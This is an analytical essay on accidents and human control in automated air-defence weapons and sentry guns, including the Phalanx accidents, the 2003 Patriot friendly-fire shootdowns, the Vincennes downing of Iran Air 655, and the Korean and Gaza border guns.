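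On land the gun fires upwards at incoming rockets and mortar shells. Aircraft may be behind the target, and rounds that miss may fall on the base or the streets around it. Crews therefore use the self-destructing rounds mentioned earlier, which explode when their tracer (the burning compound that makes their path visible) runs out.

A round that self-destructs leaves falling fragments, which are less dangerous than a live round but not harmless, and some rounds may fail to explode. If, hypothetically, one round in a hundred failed, a two-second burst of 150 rounds at the gun's highest rate would drop one or two live rounds on the ground. A small defect therefore matters more for a gun that fires so many rounds. The incoming shell also produces debris, and it may still contain explosive if the gun only breaks its casing.

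Like Iron Dome, the land version chooses its targets by where they will land. The US Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes a network of radars that detects a shell early in flight and predicts where it will come down. The gun's own radar begins close tracking only if the shell threatens the protected area. That area is the base, so people living outside it are exposed to fragments from shells the gun intercepts, and the gun does not protect them from shells heading toward them.

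An attack on Kabul airport in August 2021, on the last day of the American withdrawal, followed this pattern. Defense Daily reported that attackers fired five rockets and the gun destroyed one. Three landed outside the airfield, and the fifth landed inside without endangering American personnel. The Pentagon described how the attack affected the mission and its own people, but said little about anyone near the three rockets that landed outside.

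The gun cannot recognise friendly aircraft by their transponders, so the land version's command system blocks fire in zones around known flight paths. This protects aircraft whose positions reach the network, but a helicopter that has strayed from its reported route, or that nobody reported, is less safe. The gun's commander can also ask the base commander for authorisation to engage. *Base defense a joint effort* (Harding, 2010) quotes an officer in Basra who put the warning of incoming fire at three to five seconds, while *C-RAM system protects deployed service members* (Klevemann, 2008), a US military news story from Baghdad, quotes another who put it at ten. With so little time, a commander can hardly approve individual shots and probably has to authorise fire in advance for a period or a set of conditions.

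Some naval defences may also engage surface targets such as fast attack boats, whereas land-based ones generally do not engage vehicles. According to Boulanin, this is apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders is higher on land.

### Little evidence from under the guns

It is hard to tell how often interceptions on land have hurt people below. In *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a 2006 assessment, the Pentagon's test office judged the system very effective at reducing casualties from enemy fire. The office described avoiding collateral damage and hits on friendly aircraft as aims but did not measure whether crews achieved them. It also noted that units relied on ad hoc tactics, some developed in Iraq, because the Pentagon had sent the weapon there so quickly.

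There are more figures on interceptions than on debris. Klevemann reports that the system shot down 60 to 70% of targets in tests. By 2008 more than 30 guns were protecting bases in the region, and a spokesman for the manufacturer, Raytheon, said they had defeated 105 attacks. Neither the test rate nor Raytheon's count includes what fell outside the perimeter. Iraqis who found fragments in a yard after an attack would also have had trouble telling whether the fragments came from the rocket or the gun.

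Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, compiled public information on 28 air defence systems and found it incomplete and at times contradictory. They were also uncertain about the rules under which crews use these weapons. Because so little information is public, the absence of reported injuries beneath the land-based gun's fire is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, although the gun's precautions may well have worked.

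### Accidents around the naval gun

Incidents at sea are better documented because the victims were mostly military personnel and their navies had reason to investigate. In February 1983, during an exercise, the Phalanx on the frigate *Antrim* hit its intended target, a drone, and destroyed it at close range. The wreckage bounced off the water, hit the ship and started a fire that caused significant damage. A civilian instructor on board died.

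In the other accidents, rounds hit something they should not have. Software and mechanical stops prevent Phalanx from firing into its own ship, but not into other ships nearby. On 13 October 1989 the crew of the *El Paso*, an amphibious cargo ship, was practising against a drone off the American East Coast. Phalanx hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the *Iwo Jima*, an amphibious assault ship, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

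Public summaries of that accident are second-hand and may omit details that the Navy's investigators would have considered important. They do not give the gun's mode, though the second engagement suggests that it was in automatic. The cause is plausible because a damaged drone that is still on the radar and still approaching has not clearly met either of the computer's conditions for a kill. To prevent the death, an operator would have had to switch the gun off almost immediately after the first hit. The exercise's planners had a much better opportunity to prevent it by keeping other ships out of the possible lines of fire.

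On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett* was two to three miles from the battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses an incoming missile's radar. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a later investigation into depleted uranium, reports that *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in automatic mode, malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most had slowed so much that they bounced off, but one penetrated a thin bulkhead and passed through a guest cabin. Nobody was injured.

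The department does not explain the malfunction. Chaff drifts with the wind, so it should normally have failed the gun's minimum-speed test. Accounts of the circumstances also conflict. The official version places the burst during the engagement in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm that afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left and another ship had mistaken smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch.

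Whether the attack was real affects how to judge the crew. If it was, they had a strong case for using automatic mode despite the danger to *Missouri*. If it was a false alarm, automatic mode endangered the ship without protecting anyone, although the crew could not have known that at the time. In either case, someone could have taken the gun out of automatic mode when the chaff appeared between the ships, but nobody could realistically have stopped so short a burst in time to prevent the hits.

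In the third case, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx during an exercise west of Hawaii on 4 June 1996. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported a Japanese naval official's early suggestion that a mechanical problem might be to blame. By October, an investigation by Japan's Defense Agency had instead found errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

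According to NavWeaps, a review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer ordered it to fire before the aircraft had left Phalanx's engagement area. The radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived, although the pilot needed surgery for facial cuts.

The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, or about 175 m/s, and reports two lengths for the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. The target would have followed the aircraft by about 23 seconds at the longer distance, so the officer needed only to wait, but by little more than half a second at the shorter one, which would have made the exercise extremely dangerous.

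A person could have stopped this accident more easily than either of the others, because the gun did not fire until someone gave the order. *Yugiri* is therefore poor evidence about automatic fire, though people sometimes cite it as a case of an autonomous weapon attacking an ally. It does show that requiring a person to approve each engagement offers little protection if that person is mistaken about the target.

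### A fixed gun on a closed range

In May 1994, a Phalanx on the cruiser *Lake Erie*, tied up at Pearl Harbor, accidentally fired two rounds while sailors were testing its firing circuit. Nobody knew the rounds were in the mechanism, and the software had not selected a target. Navy investigators found that the crew had not carried out the required inspections properly. The Navy believes the rounds landed on an undeveloped mountainside, and it received no reports of injuries.

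A much worse accident happened on land in South Africa on 12 October 2007, during an exercise on a military range closed to the public at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape. An Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung away from its intended line of fire and hit soldiers at neighbouring positions, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. Crews can aim the twin-barrelled 35 mm gun by hand or under power, including with directions from a fire-control computer.

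An army spokesman said soon afterwards that the computerised gun appeared to have jammed before opening fire uncontrollably, and press reports speculated about a software fault. A military board of inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure involving a broken pin in the mechanism that switches the gun between hand and powered movement. By the board's account, the gun did not mistake the soldiers for a target, so the accident shows nothing about machine recognition. Some headlines misleadingly called it the act of a killer robot.

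Whether anyone could have stopped the gun depends on how long it fired. Early newspaper reports described an officer trying to shut it down while it emptied its magazines. If it fired only one short burst, the soldiers beside it had no time to react.

Keeping civilians off the range protected them but not the gun's own crews. The gun was fixed in place, but its barrels could still turn towards the people next to it. Whether the fault lay in the software or in a pin, a physical stop limiting how far the barrels could turn, or a rule keeping everyone out of the area they could point at while the gun was loaded, could have protected those soldiers.

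## Patriot and Aegis: air defence in shared airspace

Phalanx can hit targets only within a few kilometres, so its crew can often keep other ships and aircraft out of the way. Larger air defences reach much further. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet from 25 km away, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The airspace around a Patriot battery or a warship with the US Navy's Aegis combat system often contains allied aircraft, airliners or both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot and Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

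Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen within two weeks in 2003, even though a Patriot battery has most of the features that supposedly make delegation tolerable. It stays in one place while it fights, protects a particular area, fires mainly at fast missiles and has a crew who can stop it. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after a person decided to fire.

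### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* describes how they work together. The radar detects an object and sends its readings to the control station, and a computer there calculates where an interceptor can meet the object. The battery can correct the interceptor's course by radio after launch, and the interceptor's own radar tracks the target as it closes in.

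The computer first has to classify the object. It compares the track with target profiles for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and therefore fly straight at the battery. The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an article on an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the readings the computer analyses.

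Unlike Phalanx, Patriot also recognises the coded replies of friendly transponders. The codes that mattered in Iraq were Mode 4, which is encrypted, and the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Patriot's software nevertheless counted silence as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

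### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort the interceptor in flight in both modes. The American definitions class the first mode as semi-autonomous and the second as operator-supervised.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. Safeguard was designed for altitudes where few friendly aircraft fly, and a warhead it missed could destroy a city. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they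 cope badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. In automatic mode, operators also have few opportunities to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war with unwarranted trust in automatic operation, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

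In Patriot's worst failure of the 1991 Gulf War, it did not intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) attributes this to a timing error that made the computer's tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long. Crews guarding a fixed site have good reason to keep a battery switched on, and using it this way exposed the fault.

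### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

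The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they launched.

The computer's profile for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and was so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The inquiry concluded that the Army should have used a much narrower profile based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This would have reduced protection only slightly if the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was good, and it would not have required a better radar.

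The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the transponder's Mode 4 before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. A Mode 1 reply might also have prevented it, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

The battery also had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means without that direct link, not that the weapon fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly.

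FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained and says they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry considered them fully trained but thought their training had the wrong focus. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than a Phalanx operator gets, so lack of time does not fully explain the mistake. They had no independent evidence to check the symbol on the screen against, and their training gave them little reason to look for any. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

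The US military's investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, which mostly concern those same rules and procedures.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The Patriot did not fire, but the pilot mistook its radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at the battery, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody. In a press account in the AI Incident Database, a reporter with the battery said the soldiers thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

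Pilots already knew about the danger. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns. A Patriot shot him down near Karbala on 2 April.

By then commanders had added a precaution because of the Tornado. Batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. According to Hawley, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at any track the computer has classified as a target, and the first available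 launcher fired.

Accounts differ on why the interceptor hit the jet. According to a US Central Command summary in the AI Incident Database, the battery and its headquarters both mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley believes the interceptor's seeker was searching for the non-existent missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Ding notes that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. The false track may therefore have come from radars following White's jet, which would partly reconcile the two accounts.

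In either case, nobody approved an attack on that track. A person removed the last obstacle to firing without intending to fire, and the system then fired automatically.

| Incident | What the machine did | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 22 March | Classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile | Battery crew accepted the classification and launched | 2 |
| F-16, two days later | Locked its radar on to the jet | Pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired at it | 0 |
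| F/A-18, 2 April | Reported a false ballistic missile and fired automatically | Officer ordered launchers to ready, not meaning to fire | 1 |

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for such approval. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

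### Thousands of friendly flights for each missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. If each had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target, so even a one-in-a-million error would probably have happened two or three times. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. Because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights, a very low error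 rate per aircraft still produced a high share of wrong shots.

The board identified three shortcomings. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share information as well as planners assumed, so a Patriot crew could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control and returning aircraft to have safe corridors.

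Being fixed in place did not help the batteries with any of these problems, because what was in their airspace changed by the minute and the information needed to keep up with it came from elsewhere. The Tornado's route was also part of the problem, because its crew followed published speed and height procedures that planners had written without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

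Aegis combines a long-range radar with computers and displays that track many objects at once and help a ship's crew engage them. It can automate much of the sequence from tracking to firing, but on the *Vincennes* people identified the target and authorised the launch. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, pointed out afterwards that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

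On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and headed towards the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and from testimony. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time and distances in nautical miles.

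| Time | Distance | Altitude recorded by Aegis | On the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | Crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | About 28 miles | About 7,000 ft | Ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 ft | Captain decides to wait |
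| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | Ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | First missile hits |

The first error concerned identification. Flight 655 transmitted only a Mode 3 code, which both civilian and military aircraft use, but an operator reported a Mode 2 code associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators traced the report to a quirk of the equipment. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the identification query did not follow it. The query stayed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably answered it. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship.

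The second error was about altitude. The airliner climbed throughout the flight, and Aegis recorded this correctly, but a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The captain's air warfare adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him. Captain Will Rogers, occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, relied on that advice and turned the firing key about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

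Nobody has fully explained the false reports. The petty officer may have confused the falling distance with altitude, or stress may have led him to see what he expected, which a Navy medical team called "scenario fulfilment". Ding discusses a third possibility, that he read another aircraft's altitude. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number then belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked for 4474 would have got that aircraft's altitude. Fogarty's team ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share a number at the same time. But their timeline includes an operator who called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, which lends some support to this third explanation.

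The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's computers.

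The investigation is limited as evidence because the American military was investigating itself and Iran did not provide the flight recorder or wreckage. The ship's radio warnings described it as in international waters, but Ding places it in Iranian waters. Still, the findings contradicted several of the Pentagon's first public claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted Crowe's early description of an aircraft diving outside its air corridor with Fogarty's finding that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor.

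### What an air corridor tells a crew

Flight 655 was about 3.4 miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide. Rogers considered this suspicious because the airliners his crew had observed kept to the centreline. His air warfare adviser's display showed the corridor as a single line, which made it easy to forget its width.

Even a perfect map of the commercial routes would not have settled the aircraft's identity. Eighteen of these routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed them. A crew could expect civilian aircraft in a corridor but could not rule out military ones. On a closed firing range, by contrast, almost anything that appears is either a target or a safety violation.

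Airline timetables were also of little help. The crew consulted one, but flight 655 left 27 minutes late. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through one control centre in the region in a week, and the Department of Defense found that individual ships could hardly keep accurate schedules for so many.

The airliner's failure to answer the ship's warnings also revealed little about its pilot's intent. The pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the international distress frequency. Even a pilot who was listening might not have realised which aircraft the ship meant, because the warnings gave its course and speed but not its transponder code. A military pilot might have noticed the ship's fire-control radar, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects it.

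Obeying a warning could be dangerous too. A month earlier, the American frigate *Halyburton* had ordered a British Airways flight approaching Dubai to turn. The pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

Fogarty's team concluded that the Navy had designed its tools for identifying aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach farther and act faster than the sensors needed to evaluate a target. Crowe likewise blamed "geography" for reducing the advantages of Aegis so close to an airfield. Both were describing a weapon used outside the conditions that made its speed and range useful. But the cruiser was there partly by choice, since commanders had sent it to counter Iran's shore-based missiles and its captain had taken it towards the gunboats.

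The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew recognised it as a probable airliner. They had an easier task, because the aircraft was not flying towards them and they were not fighting gunboats. Their judgement suggests that a crew could reach the right answer from the available data, at least when under less pressure.

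### Too much trust in the machine, or too little

Many specialists blame the Patriot shootdowns on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Hawley argues that the Army trusted Patriot naively and turned its operators into monitors, a job people do badly. People struggle to stay alert through many uneventful hours, and operators who rarely control a system themselves are slow to take over when it fails. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the regulations require.

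This fits the Tornado well. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because the officer there wanted a second look but lost track of what the automatic mode would do. It does not fit the *Vincennes*, whose crew believed one another rather than the computer, which had the altitude right. Early press coverage, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, blamed the sailors for misreading their data under the pressure of combat.

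The official investigation reached a similar view, emphasising stress and how the crew had divided its work. Poor procedures also contributed to the Patriot cases. Someone should have loaded the Mode 1 codes, and planners should have kept returning aircraft clear of the batteries. These ordinary organisational failures could also have led to deaths with a much less automated weapon.

Ding proposes a third explanation, that the design of both weapons made their operators likely to fail. Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, was an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he could not persuade the company. Operators instead had to compare, in their heads or on scratch pads, an aircraft's altitudes at different times. Ding blames a development process in which the people who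 would use the software saw it too late to change it.

There is strong evidence that the displays were poor, and the official reviewers partly agreed. Crowe recommended that the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude, indicate whether a contact was ascending or descending. Crowe also found that Aegis had performed as designed, which is compatible with this recommendation because a system can meet its specification and still present vital information badly.

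Ding is less convincing in doubting that more experienced Patriot crews could have reduced the risk substantially. The British inquiry listed training among the causes of the Tornado's loss and found that a short delay would probably have led to a correct classification. A crew who had practised with false alarms might well have waited. Hawley wants much deeper training but doubts that any amount would make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon. The Army later taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

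The three explanations lead to different remedies, and none would have prevented every case. Requiring a person to approve each shot might have saved the F/A-18, since the officer had not decided to fire, but it would not have saved the Tornado or flight 655, because people approved those launches. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed information independent of the classification they were supposed to check. The crew of the *Vincennes* already had such information on their consoles, but needed someone with the time and the duty to compare it with what their colleagues were reporting.

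More recent incidents are harder to interpret. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats a 2026 shootdown in which nobody died as a warning about automation. Whether the warning is justified depends on which weapon fired, what mode it was in and what its crew approved.

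## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

Sentry guns share most of the features that lead militaries to let air defences fire automatically. They stay in one place, guard one stretch of ground and have operators watching through their cameras. But their targets are people, and the armies that use them have generally required a person to order each shot. In 2017 Boulanin found only three models: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, both South Korean, and Israel's Sentry Tech.

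### What the SGR-A1 does when it detects someone

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 to watch the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between North and South Korea. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the robot has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile away at night. Its machine gun has a range of about 800 metres, so the robot can usually detect people long before they are in range. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the software distinguishes humans from animals and other objects.

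When the robot detects an intruder, it alerts a command centre. It can issue a spoken warning and recognise some gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. A July 2010 news agency story, reposted as *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), reports that operators who cannot identify an intruder by video or audio can order the robot to fire its gun or a grenade launcher. If that wording is accurate, the procedure is troubling, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Boulanin reports that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

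StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea halted a plan to replace some of its guards on the North Korean border with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect people trying to cross. The army tried again in 2010 with a robot that cost 400 million won, then about $330,000.

Accounts differ on where that robot stood. The agency story puts it at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ, and Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) puts it on the southern side. Boulanin says the SGR-A1 never entered the zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, but the army tried it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

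### Could it fire without approval?

Sources have disagreed about this since 2007. Velez-Green collected many of the early claims, and Human Rights Watch (2012) and others added their own.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team | A human "should" make the final decision to shoot | Velez-Green |
| 2007 | Samsung, in *Popular Science* | A person must engage a key before pressing the fire button | Velez-Green |
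| 2008 | California Polytechnic State University, for the US Office of Naval Research | The robot has an autonomous function | Velez-Green |
| 2010 | Huh Kwang-hak, a Samsung spokesman | The robot can watch automatically but cannot fire automatically | Velez-Green |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch | The robot can fire if a human grants the command | Human Rights Watch |
| 2015 | Velez-Green | Reliable reports indicate a supervised automatic mode, but this is not certain | Velez-Green |
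| March 2016 | A participant in the ICRC's expert meeting | Korean sentry weapons need a person to launch an attack | ICRC |
| 2017 | Boulanin | The robot reportedly can only alert an operator, who then takes control | Boulanin |

Velez-Green takes Yoo's "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision itself. That is possible, but an engineer might say the same thing about a robot designed to need approval. Samsung's denials are also weak evidence, since the company and the South Korean government had good reason to avoid the label "killer robot". But many reports of an automatic mode are press accounts that may just have repeated one another.

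How soldiers used the weapon is less disputed. In the accounts of the SGR-A1 in operation, an operator orders it to fire, and none describes it shooting anyone without approval. In April 2016 the ICRC concluded that the sentry weapons then in use "apparently" still relied on remote control to start an attack. A few months later it noted that some reports still described such weapons as having an automatic mode, and that a software upgrade might be enough to remove the need for approval.

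The Super aEgis II had an automatic mode, which its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed to carry out the whole sequence alone, including questioning the people it detected. Boulanin reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. According to the company, every user had chosen that mode. These users included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the guns to protect air bases and other important sites. This is a manufacturer's account of its own customers, but it suggests that buyers did not want all the autonomy available, even for a fixed gun.

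### Who fires Sentry Tech

Sentry Tech is a remote-controlled machine gun made by the Israeli company Rafael. Israel's army began using it on the Gaza fence in about 2008 under the name Spot and Strike. Shachtman (2009), in *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?*, described plans for "automated kill zones", although fibre-optic cable would connect each gun to a remote operator. A speaker told the ICRC meeting that the army used Sentry Tech only by remote control.

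Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010) describes how soldiers authorise a shot. A lookout, always a woman and usually several kilometres from the gun, notices someone on her screen and judges from their gait and what they carry whether they might be an attacker. Her shift commander checks the screen. The battalion commander or a deputy then decides whether to open fire, and an officer in the next room controls one of the gun's two safety catches. The lookout aims with a joystick and presses a button. The commander may also order a warning shot, or try to scare the person away by opening the dome that covers the gun.

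Several people therefore have a chance to prevent a mistake, but they may all be relying on the same camera image. The crew that shot down the Tornado similarly had nothing independent to check their screen against. The Gaza operators, by contrast, could also draw on drones and ground sensors. They had at least a year's experience in the area, and each had learned to recognise the people who regularly came to her stretch of land.

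### Why people are harder targets than missiles

Unlike an incoming missile, a person can surrender or turn out to be a civilian. Soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, while civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Boulanin found that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and motion, which do not show whether a person is a lawful target.

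Engineers have tried to make sentry guns better at distinguishing attackers from other people. The SGR-A1 detects raised arms as a sign of surrender, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform, but this would not help with a North Korean soldier who crosses the border to defect, because he may have the same uniform and rifle as an attacker.

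There is also usually time to get a person's approval before firing. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 18 minutes to cover 1.5 km, while the missile in the Phalanx example takes five seconds. Approval on the Gaza fence took less than two minutes, according to Haaretz. In two minutes a walker covers about 170 metres, and a person running at 4 metres per second covers 480. The delay is therefore serious if the runner starts close to the fence, but minor if they start a kilometre away.

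Velez-Green makes the best case for an automatic mode. A sniper may fire and disappear before an operator can respond, and attackers who cross at many points at once could overwhelm operators who each control several guns. Seoul is only about 35 miles from the DMZ, so South Korea has little time to respond. He argues that automatic guns would deter an invasion by making it less likely to succeed.

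This is a good argument for using an automatic mode during an invasion, but a much weaker one for using it on an ordinary night, when the gun is more likely to detect one frightened person than an infantry attack. Velez-Green would use such guns only where an army can keep civilians out, because a supervisor would probably be too late to save the first people wrongly shot.

Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Boulanin reports that some consider an automatic anti-personnel gun necessarily unlawful because it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or weigh proportionality. Others would allow one where it is reasonable to expect no civilians and the force would be proportionate, citing the DMZ as an example. The ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people in any location.

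### An empty strip and a farmed one

The DMZ is about 250 km long, and fences, mines and soldiers keep almost everyone out. Velez-Green writes that there are no civilians in it and that most refugees from North Korea travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the zone as an enemy.

But having few civilians in an area doesn't mean that anyone who appears there is probably a soldier. StrategyPage (2020), a less reliable source than the others, reports that most of the incidents involve North Koreans seeking asylum in the South. Guards warn them, and they usually either identify themselves or turn around. Suppose that ten people cross in a year and nine of them are refugees. A gun that detected people perfectly and fired at all of them would cause few deaths, because the zone is nearly empty, but nine of its ten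 targets would be refugees.

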